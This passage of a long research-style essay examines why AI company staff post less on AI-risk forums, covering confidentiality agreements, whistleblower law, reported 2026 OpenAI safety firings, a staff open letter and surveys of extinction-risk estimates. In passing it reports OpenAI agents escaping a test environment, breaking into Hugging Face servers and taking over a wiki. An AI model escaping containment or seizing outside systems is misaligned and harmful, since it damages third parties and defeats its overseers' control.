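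A former employee who left in mid-2022 confirmed signing a secret agreement, but thought Anthropic had not acted that badly. Another, who left in June 2023, was never under one. A commenter with a startup checked two severance templates, one from an investor and one from a law firm, and found both clauses in each. The commenter also argued that the stakes were much lower than at OpenAI, since someone who refused to sign would probably lose only a few weeks' or months' extra pay.

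### What the law protects

California has since passed an AI safety law with whistleblower protections. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

According to Charlie Bullock of the legal policy group LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), existing law generally protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government, to law enforcement or to someone inside their company. It does not protect disclosures to the press or to private outsiders, and Bullock thought it probably should not. On this reading, builders with confidential evidence of danger may be able to take it to a government agency, but would have no protection if they posted it on LessWrong.

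Even staff who complain internally may find retaliation hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues point to a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Coworkers who cannot tell which account is true may keep quiet.

Congress may add protections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals on frontier AI that were before Congress by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Staff would then have a specialist agency to approach, but forum members would learn what staff reported only if somebody published it.

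### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. That July, the company had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluation group METR to investigate, and Korbak was the technical contact.

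On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI had to guess what was allowed. They asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

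By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of the fired safety team members a different explanation or none. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Korbak in a meeting that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and said she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he removed sensitive details from anything he shared. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

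OpenAI said its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations.

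OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The three say they never shared confidential information outside OpenAI. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company may have been unusually worried about secrecy for reasons unrelated to safety research.

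On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

The dispute concerns private contacts with outsiders, not forum posts. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other staff could become more cautious, because they cannot see the evidence and do not know exactly which conduct led to the dismissals. It is unclear how many have, because Korbak and colleagues no longer work there and people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to say so.

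Being fired can also free people to speak. OpenAI fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. That June he published a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence and its dangers. He no longer needed a manager's goodwill, though leaving a company does not usually end a duty of confidentiality.

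### Should safety staff call for a halt?

In 2025, two LessWrong members argued that many safety-minded staff at AI companies were hiding an opinion they were free to express. These staff thought the race to build more capable AI was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control, and would prefer a ban. The two members wanted them to say publicly that a ban would be better than the race, and to press their companies to let colleagues say so without retaliation, but did not ask all of them to resign. They also argued that everyone else should praise staff who spoke out and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined and said nothing.

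Their main reason was that companies and countries are unlikely to stop together unless each knows that others would support it. They compared this with the Cold War, when the United States kept building warheads but also signalled that it wanted a mutual agreement. On this view, a person can work at an AI company and ask governments to stop all such companies at once without being hypocritical. Another participant had heard that when some politicians learn that experts fear extinction, they ask whether those experts support stopping.

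Some company staff disagreed with the demand itself. One OpenAI employee felt good about speeding up AI development and thought superintelligence had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering people in the next few decades. The employee opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, and because computing power would accumulate during the pause and be available to everyone when it ended. But the employee would support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Another participant had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause but now thought it premature, since early calls could use up political support that would be more useful later.

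A safety researcher at Google DeepMind thought a ban had no realistic political chance and expected that publicly calling for one would reduce their influence inside the company. The researcher was not worried about being fired, but thought senior staff might come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and listen to them less. Arguing in internal channels seemed safer and more likely to change colleagues' minds.

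Others found the risks smaller. An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities and supports a global moratorium regularly said so inside the company and reported few bad consequences, but did not expect the same to be true elsewhere. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, but in hindsight could often find nothing concrete to be afraid of. These comments predate the October 2026 dismissals, which may have changed how risky speaking out seems at OpenAI.

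The DeepMind researcher also doubted that as many as 50 company employees would publicly call for everyone to stop. By October 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Korbak and colleagues. The researcher may still be right, because the petition's title suggests a slower pace rather than a halt. But the signatures suggest that many staff will sign a statement about the speed of AI development when others do the same.

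One critic of the 2025 proposal called it an attempted threat, because staff who stayed silent would lose other people's respect. Another expected the norm to push people to state views more extreme than their own. If that happened, more builders would speak publicly, but readers would learn less about what they believed.

### Podcasts, newspapers and posts

The DeepMind researcher, describing how large companies tend to work rather than a written policy, said staff usually have more freedom to post online than to give interviews. Companies let employees speak to journalists if they trust those employees not to produce damaging headlines. Their communications departments often demand the right to edit podcast episodes, and podcasters have a reason to agree if they want to interview other employees. An employee who criticised the AI race on a podcast might lose permission to give interviews,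 and could eventually be fired for giving them without it. Posting something provocative on social media would be a much smaller offence, even if the post spread widely.

Staff can also soften their wording. The researcher gave the example of saying "self exfiltration" rather than that an AI might escape the data centre. The researcher tried to say only true things in interviews, but admitted that listeners might still misjudge the researcher's overall views, and thought the interviews were worth that risk. Another participant objected that when safety researchers sound cheerful, listeners conclude that scientists have the dangers under control. This participant thought that researchers who consider the race reckless should say so whenever they discuss their work, and should consider leaving if their employer forbids it.

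### How each constraint tilts the debate

Confidentiality agreements prevent both a company's critics and its defenders from citing unpublished test results that would support their case. But the company can choose which results to publish, so the available facts probably make it look better than the full set would. Outsiders sometimes uncover what a company has not disclosed. According to Nolan, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, which the company had reportedly known about for months.

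Non-disparagement agreements silence only critics of the company, who may not be worried about AI. A former employee would also disparage the company by saying it exaggerated the dangers to make its products seem powerful. But Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the 2024 letter wanted to warn people. If most people bound by these agreements are like them, the agreements make builders seem less worried than they are.

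Media rules can block both careless boasts and alarming remarks, but a safety researcher's warning is more likely to produce the headlines that communications staff fear. So the rules probably make interviews more reassuring than private conversations. They probably affect debate forums less, because staff can usually post there without approval.

Fear of managers and fear of hostility on forums can skew the debate in opposite directions. Staff who call for a halt may annoy their managers, while those who defend their employer on LessWrong may face the hostility that other staff have described. Suppose that the imaginary forum of 100 members described earlier, whose average estimate was 36%, consisted entirely of builders. If fear of managers silenced half of the 40 who put the risk at 60%, the average among those still speaking would fall to 30%. If hostility on the forum instead silenced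 half of the 60 who put it at 20%, the average would rise to about 43%. Non-disparagement agreements and fear of managers mostly have the first effect, whereas forum members who suspect that the absence of builders has made their debate too pessimistic are usually thinking of the second.

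## Where do builders discuss risk instead?

Builders who rarely post on the forums may still discuss AI risk elsewhere. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter about the risk of AI progress getting out of control. Others write for company blogs, publish essays, post on X or appear on podcasts. Forum members can follow these discussions, but they often cannot reply where the original audience will see their response.

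### The 1,224-signature letter

The signatories wrote that the leading AI companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they were worried about how the technology was advancing but did not want a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

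The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after publication, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The AI researcher Andrew Trask had compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
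| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The companies also employ recruiters and sales staff, some of whom signed, so these figures don't measure the share of builders who signed. Google's figure is especially doubtful because its signatories included people outside DeepMind, such as a security chief at Google Cloud.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 signatories, including 62 from Meta. Several signatories work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and forum readers seldom hear from capabilities staff like these. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of that work every month and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of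 every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

Signing the letter was fairly safe at some companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous. Some may have feared consequences, and others may just have wanted privacy.

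The signatories did not all agree, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. At Anthropic, Jeremy Hadfield did not think the pace was dangerous yet, while Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's whole project "insane and suicidal".

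People who sign a letter also don't have to defend their position. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories, about 6%, left a public comment, and they did not answer one another. In a clause-by-clause review of the text, Nate Soares of MIRI objected to the phrase "emerging risks", arguing that ordinary readers might think of AI models breaking out of test environments while signatories could have human extinction in mind. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was right because it let more people sign. Someone who writes a forum post can explain which meaning they intended, but no one can do so on behalf of all 1,224 signatories.

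The letter influenced people who follow the forums' arguments. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, became more optimistic that society would choose wisely, and so did thezvi. They learned from the letter that many builders were worried, and they didn't need a debate to learn that. But the letter is weak evidence that builders moved their discussions of risk away from the forums, because some signers may never have posted on one. The 96% of employees who had not signed by the first evening may have disagreed with the letter or not seen it.

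### Who answers back?

| Venue | Who speaks | Who can answer in public |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Staff of all kinds | Critics, on their own pages |
| Company research blog | Mostly safety staff | Readers on other sites, such as LessWrong |
| Executive's essay | Senior staff | Journalists and bloggers, on their own pages |
| X | Anyone with an account | Anyone with an account, usually briefly |
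| Podcast | Staff with their employer's approval | The host |
| Internal channels | Staff | Nobody outside the company |

OpenAI opened an alignment research blog in December 2025 for work that is too early or too narrow for a full paper. The introductory post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook and invites feedback. *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, an employee's post on LessWrong, explains that a lot of research and thinking previously had nowhere to go because it was often too short or informal for the company's main blog, and "most OpenAI researchers aren't on LessWrong".

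The announcement led to an exchange of a kind that company blogs usually lack. *Hello World* had said that OpenAI researches how to develop and deploy AI capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. Habryka objected beneath the announcement that he had hoped a safety team would try to find out whether anyone could do this safely, and would argue against doing it if not. Someone from OpenAI replied that the company should not do it unless it was safe, and added a link in the blog post to an earlier statement that said so. The post's opening sentence now includes the word "safely". An OpenAI safety researcher then explained the remaining disagreement. The researcher expected to learn more by testing one approach as it developed than by trying to settle in advance whether any approach could be safe.

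Google DeepMind's safety team has used the forums more directly. In the same thread, one of its members said the team mostly posted informal research straight to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The member thought a separate website would mainly attach the company's brand to the work, which helps the company more than the reader. For at least one paper, the team wrote a LessWrong post for AI safety specialists and one on its Medium blog for machine-learning researchers with some interest in the subject.

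The team now also has its own newsletter. When the team summarized its work in 2024, in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a reader on the Alignment Forum asked how large the relevant teams were and learned that they had 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. The next major summary, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* by Shah and Farquhar, came out in the newsletter.

Executives have less reason to answer strangers, but their essays may matter more. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in 2026 that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *An Alien Mind*, he also described a night at the office in 2023, after early results had convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people.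 Forum members say they miss this kind of first-hand testimony. They discussed the essay under a separate LessWrong post, *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, which paraphrased its main points.

Posts on X reach people who may never visit LessWrong. After signing the letter, Vie McCoy of OpenAI addressed "my accelerationist followers", who want AI to advance quickly, and promised to fight any permanent pause. So a builder on X may face pressure from people who think forum users worry too much.

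On a podcast, the host asks questions on the audience's behalf. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours challenged Rohin Shah's relatively optimistic views in an interview recorded in December 2025. A good host can press a guest for hours, which few commenters manage, but a listener with a better objection has no way to raise it.

### What readers lose when critics cannot reply

Anyone who reads a claim can see an objection posted directly below it and whether the author answered. Most of those readers will miss an objection posted on another site, so the author can ignore it without looking evasive. Forum members are also at a disadvantage if they know Pachocki's essay only from a LessWrong summary, because they are judging a paraphrase that he may not be there to correct.

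Forum readers can also misjudge what builders are doing when builders don't post. In a 2023 LessWrong thread on OpenAI's alignment plans, one reader had noticed fewer Alignment Forum posts about debate and wondered whether researchers outside OpenAI had lost faith in it. In this method, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Someone from OpenAI replied that many people at DeepMind and Anthropic were still optimistic about debate and had been running experiments, but that most of those working on it didn't post much on the forums.

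Letting readers reply does not guarantee a good discussion, as the Anthropic employee's complaints about LessWrong show. Some builders probably write more openly on a blog because they don't expect an argument there. The forums are better off with an essay that doesn't allow comments than with no essay.

### Nobody has counted posts by employer

No one seems to have published a count of forum posts by authors' employers over time. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) comes closest. It looked at everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum over about six months and found roughly 80 people who did not work at any of the organisations on a list that included OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. It left out employees of the listed organisations to avoid counting them twice, so it doesn't show how many forum authors each company employed. It also covers only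 one period, so it cannot show a decline.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares companies over time by counting research posts on their own sites. A commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the count had probably missed. A count of LessWrong posts would likewise miss posts by builders who had moved to another venue.

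To measure the effect of joining an AI company, a researcher would need a panel (a set of accounts followed over several years) with the dates when their owners changed employers. Neel Nanda, for example, was an independent researcher when he wrote some of the Alignment Forum's top posts of 2022, and now works at Google DeepMind. Sorting old posts by current employer would credit DeepMind with work he did before he joined.

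The researcher would then match each person who joined an AI company with a similar member who did not. Before the joining date, the two should have posted about equally often, written about similar subjects and been on the site for about as long. Let J0 and J1 be the joiners' average number of posts and comments a month before and after they joined, and let C0 and C1 be the averages for the matched members over the same months. The estimated effect of joining is

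(J1 − J0) − (C1 − C0)

With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined an AI company | 6.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 |
| Matched members who did not join | 6.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

Those who joined posted four fewer times a month, but similar members were posting less anyway, so joining accounts for a drop of only 2.5 posts a month. The averages must include people who stopped posting altogether.

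Some of the remaining fall could come from starting any demanding job. A second comparison group, of members who went to work for safety nonprofits, would help separate this from the effect of working for an AI company. The researcher should also start measuring at least a year before people were hired, in case they posted more than usual to impress employers, as some Stack Overflow members seem to have done.

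A few prolific writers could distort the averages. The curve fitted to the 2022 Alignment Forum data implies that about 80 people posted once in six months, 16 posted twice and 6 posted three times, with one author far above everyone else. If such a prolific author took a job, the drop in posts could make it look as if many people had left. The share of members who post at all in a given month would be a steadier measure.

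Pseudonyms are harder to account for, because a builder who switches to an anonymous account on joining a company would seem to have stopped posting. The site's administrators might be able to spot some of these cases, but members might reasonably object to having their identities matched with their employers.

Well-known examples cannot replace such a study, because readers notice the company staff who still post and remember the departures of writers who used to be prominent. If 200 forum members had joined AI companies and 50 of them still posted, one observer could correctly name ten who stayed and another could name ten who left. Neither list would show that three quarters had stopped posting, or what share of a similar group who never joined had also stopped.

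### Safety staff and capabilities staff

Safety staff at AI companies still use the forums. Members of Google DeepMind's team post research there, OpenAI staff have answered criticism there, and the Anthropic employee who explained their reluctance to comment did so on LessWrong. It is unknown whether they post less than they did before they were hired.

Most capabilities staff may never have posted on the forums. One employee's remark that most OpenAI researchers are not on LessWrong is an impression, but it fits the forums' own descriptions of who left, in which capabilities staff play a small part. If it is right, the forums mainly failed to attract these staff rather than losing them, and the panel study would not show this because it could follow only people who had accounts. A researcher could test this by asking a random sample of AI company employees whether they had ever posted.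 The 867 people who signed the 2026 letter by name on its first day would be easier to find, and many gave their job titles, but they are probably more worried about AI than their colleagues and so more likely to have used the forums.

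## Do builders hold different views from the people who stay?

Builders who leave a forum change its average opinion only if they disagree with the members who stay. Nobody seems to have asked both groups the same question about AI risk, so the nearest substitute is to compare surveys of AI researchers with surveys of people who work on AI safety. AI researchers typically put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster at about 5%. In 2026, a group of AI safety leaders typically put the chance of such a disaster, from any cause, at 25%. But most of these surveys don't allow readers to separate the answers of people who work at AI companies from the rest, and there is little other evidence about their views.

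### What AI researchers expect

The best-known survey of the field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In October 2023, its organisers wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 2,778 people, about 15%, took part. The organisers ran another round in 2024 but had not yet released its results when they answered their critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

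Participants got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random:

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median estimate | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

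Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, which includes it, yet its median estimate was higher. The two groups hardly differed, with 47% of one and 51% of the other giving at least 10%. The medians are rough because many people answer in round numbers, so a few extra answers of 10% were enough to raise one from 5% to 10%.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for such numbers because they think requests for forecasts treat researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hide how uncertain they are. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked the open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% concerned existential risk and another 4% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, and 8.8% of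 answers concerned misinformation.

These results are compatible with a median extinction estimate of 5%. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and misinformation is already here could reasonably name misinformation as the bigger worry. The open question measures what researchers think about most, which is closer to what they would post about on a forum, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

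The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, could show how such opinions change. It surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in repeated waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a wave in which they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in a 2026 wave, panellists updated forecasts they had made the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040. When the same people answer twice, a change in their average answer comes from people changing their minds, not from people joining or leaving. No forum has comparable records of its members' opinions.

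But LEAP's results are easy to misread. In one question, experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. Their average answer was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

### Who answers a survey about AI?

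Survey results can mislead if worried researchers are more likely to answer. This error, called nonresponse bias, arises when those who answer hold different views from those who do not. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a survey. If 200 of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 40% and the other 800 put it at 5%, the mean estimate across all 1,000 is 12%.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Estimate |
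|---|---|---|---|
| More worried | 200 | 60 | 40% |
| Less worried | 800 | 80 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | mean of answers: 20% |

The survey's mean is 8 points too high because 30% of the worried group answered but only 10% of the others did. If 10% of each group had answered, the mean would have been correct despite the low response rate.

The error equals the share of nonrespondents multiplied by the gap between the mean for respondents and the mean for nonrespondents. Here that is 0.86 × (20 − 10.7), or 8 points. The same formula gives the effect of members leaving a forum, with leavers in place of nonrespondents.

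The median in this example is still 5%, because less worried people gave most of the answers. But if half of the worried group had answered, their 100 answers would have outnumbered the other 80, and the median would have risen to 40%.

Critics of the Expert Survey suspected that the researchers who replied differed from those who didn't. A commenter under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) thought that researchers with little concern about AI might not have opened it. One invited researcher, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, had ignored the email because she does not usually do extra work for strangers, and she suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. A skew toward junior people would matter little for the extinction figures, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

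The organisers tried to limit self-selection by worried people. They paid participants, sent reminders, and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when they saw the word "extinction". The organisers also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as invitees in general, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had done their first degree in Asia also took part less often, but they gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their underrepresentation made the results look less worrying.

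In the most convincing check, AI Impacts looked only at participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all participants called the subject a particular interest, so AI safety enthusiasts cannot have produced the median by answering in large numbers. The check is less reassuring about the mean, because a few very worried people can raise a mean without moving the median, as in the example above.

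O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is more exposed to the same problem. They invited 99,516 authors and offered no payment. Their published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but their analysis covers only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. They acknowledge some self-selection. If people worried about extinction ignored the survey because it seemed to be about broader social questions, the 3.4% is too low, but the results don't show whether they did.

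### What people in AI safety circles expect

In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed the guests, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 guests who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

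The question did not mention AI, so the answers can include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The answers also depend on what "disempowerment" means. One guest put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which the guest thought might not make the future bad.

The summit also does not represent everyone who worries about AI. A critic on the EA Forum complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas. Another commenter listed several other clusters, including campaigners for a pause, academic researchers, and a group around Anthropic that was more in favour of racing ahead. An average of the guests' views could hide a large disagreement between people at an AI company and people who want to stop it.

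In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, contacted about 117 people for *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). They worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, or about 38%. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. When he asked about the same loss of value caused by too little technical safety research, the median was 20%. Both questions cover much more than extinction, since a future far better than the present could still fall drastically short of what was possible.

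Forum members may overestimate how well they know what safety staff believe, as Bensinger did. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a disaster from unsolved safety problems above 10%. In his later survey, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations (58%) put it above 10%. He thought that opinion in the field had partly shifted since 2017, but also that his prediction had been too confident.

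He also noticed that people who gave high estimates left many more substantive comments, though he could not explain why. If worried people also write more on forums, readers will see more worry than the members feel on average, even if nobody has left.

LessWrong's own census mainly describes the people who stayed, because regular readers were the most likely to see the announcement and people who had stopped visiting were the least likely. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) was open to anyone who came across it, including people who felt only loosely connected to the community. It had no list of invited people, so there is no way to calculate a response rate.

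Self-selection can skew a group's views even when nobody leaves. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the Expert Survey. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys, which may explain some of the gap. But people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most to begin with, and the same may be true of people who join a forum about AI risk.

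| Group | Outcome | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023, surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Extinction or disempowerment because of AI | About 15% of those contacted | 5% |
| AI risk specialists in 2021, surveyed by Bensinger | A much less valuable future because AI did not do what was intended | 44 of about 117 | 30% |
| AI safety leaders in 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 59 summit guests | 25% |
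| Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Almost the same as for AI researchers | People who came to the event | 40–60% |

Differences in wording probably account for part of the gap. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts and specialists in existential risk answered the same question, which asked only about AI causing extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3% and the specialists' was 4.75%. With only 15 specialists, the study could easily have missed a larger difference, but the gap it found was much smaller than the one between 5% and 25%.

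Even if the whole gap is real, the gap between the builders who left the forums and the members who stayed may be smaller. Most AI researchers in the Expert Survey had never been particularly interested in AI risk and had probably never posted about it on a forum. A builder who once cared enough to argue on LessWrong was probably more worried than those researchers. Suppose builders made up 10% of a forum's members and all left, and the remaining members' mean estimate was 34%, like the summit guests'. If the builders' mean had been 16%, like the AI researchers', the forum's mean would have risen by 1.8 points. If the builders' mean had been 28%, it would have risen by 0.6 points.

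### Do people worry less because they know less?

Forum members sometimes suspect that AI researchers are unworried because they haven't heard the arguments for AI risk. Severin Field tested part of this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, about 10% of the 1,090 he emailed. He asked how well they knew various technical terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

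Many experts did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running. For "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%.

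The least worried experts tended to know these terms least well. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. The correlations are modest, though Field calls the overall link strong. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

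Field favors the explanation that unfamiliarity keeps concern low, and that people would worry more if they understood the arguments. But concern could also lead people to read about AI safety and learn its terms, or a person's job could produce both familiarity and concern. Safety researchers need to know the vocabulary, and most of those in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship. A few very worried people who knew every term could have created much of the correlation, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among everyone else.

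Field's survey included an experiment that randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages. Three warned about advanced technology, including an account of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main obstacle to concern, a clear explanation might have changed opinions more. However, each passage took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

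Some builders know the arguments and reject them. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, who criticised the forum's use of analogies, already understood alignment. Ignorance of the arguments more plausibly explains the views of capabilities researchers who have never used the forums. To test this, a researcher could offer a long course on AI safety to a random half of a group of new AI engineers and compare the two halves' estimates of AI risk a year later.

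### What do AI company staff think?

Most surveys of AI researchers find their participants through published papers. Companies keep much of their most advanced work secret, so these surveys may miss capabilities researchers who no longer publish. Among the people O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The surveys also tend to group everyone in business as "industry", whether they build fraud detection software for a bank or train frontier models at OpenAI.

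In these broad categories, industry looks about as worried as academia, or slightly less so. In AI Impacts' 2023 Expert Survey, both groups gave median estimates of at least 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%).

Field separated safety researchers from the rest, which turned out to matter much more than separating industry from academia. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, the average responses were:

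| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages are consistent with answers from only 7 safety researchers and 14 people in industry, so the small difference between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. The much larger difference between safety researchers and everyone else is less likely to be due to chance. It suggests that in a forum that kept its safety staff but never attracted capabilities staff, most of the views would come from the more worried group.

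However, when Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, and four had done so before. Automated AI research was later the subject of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter.

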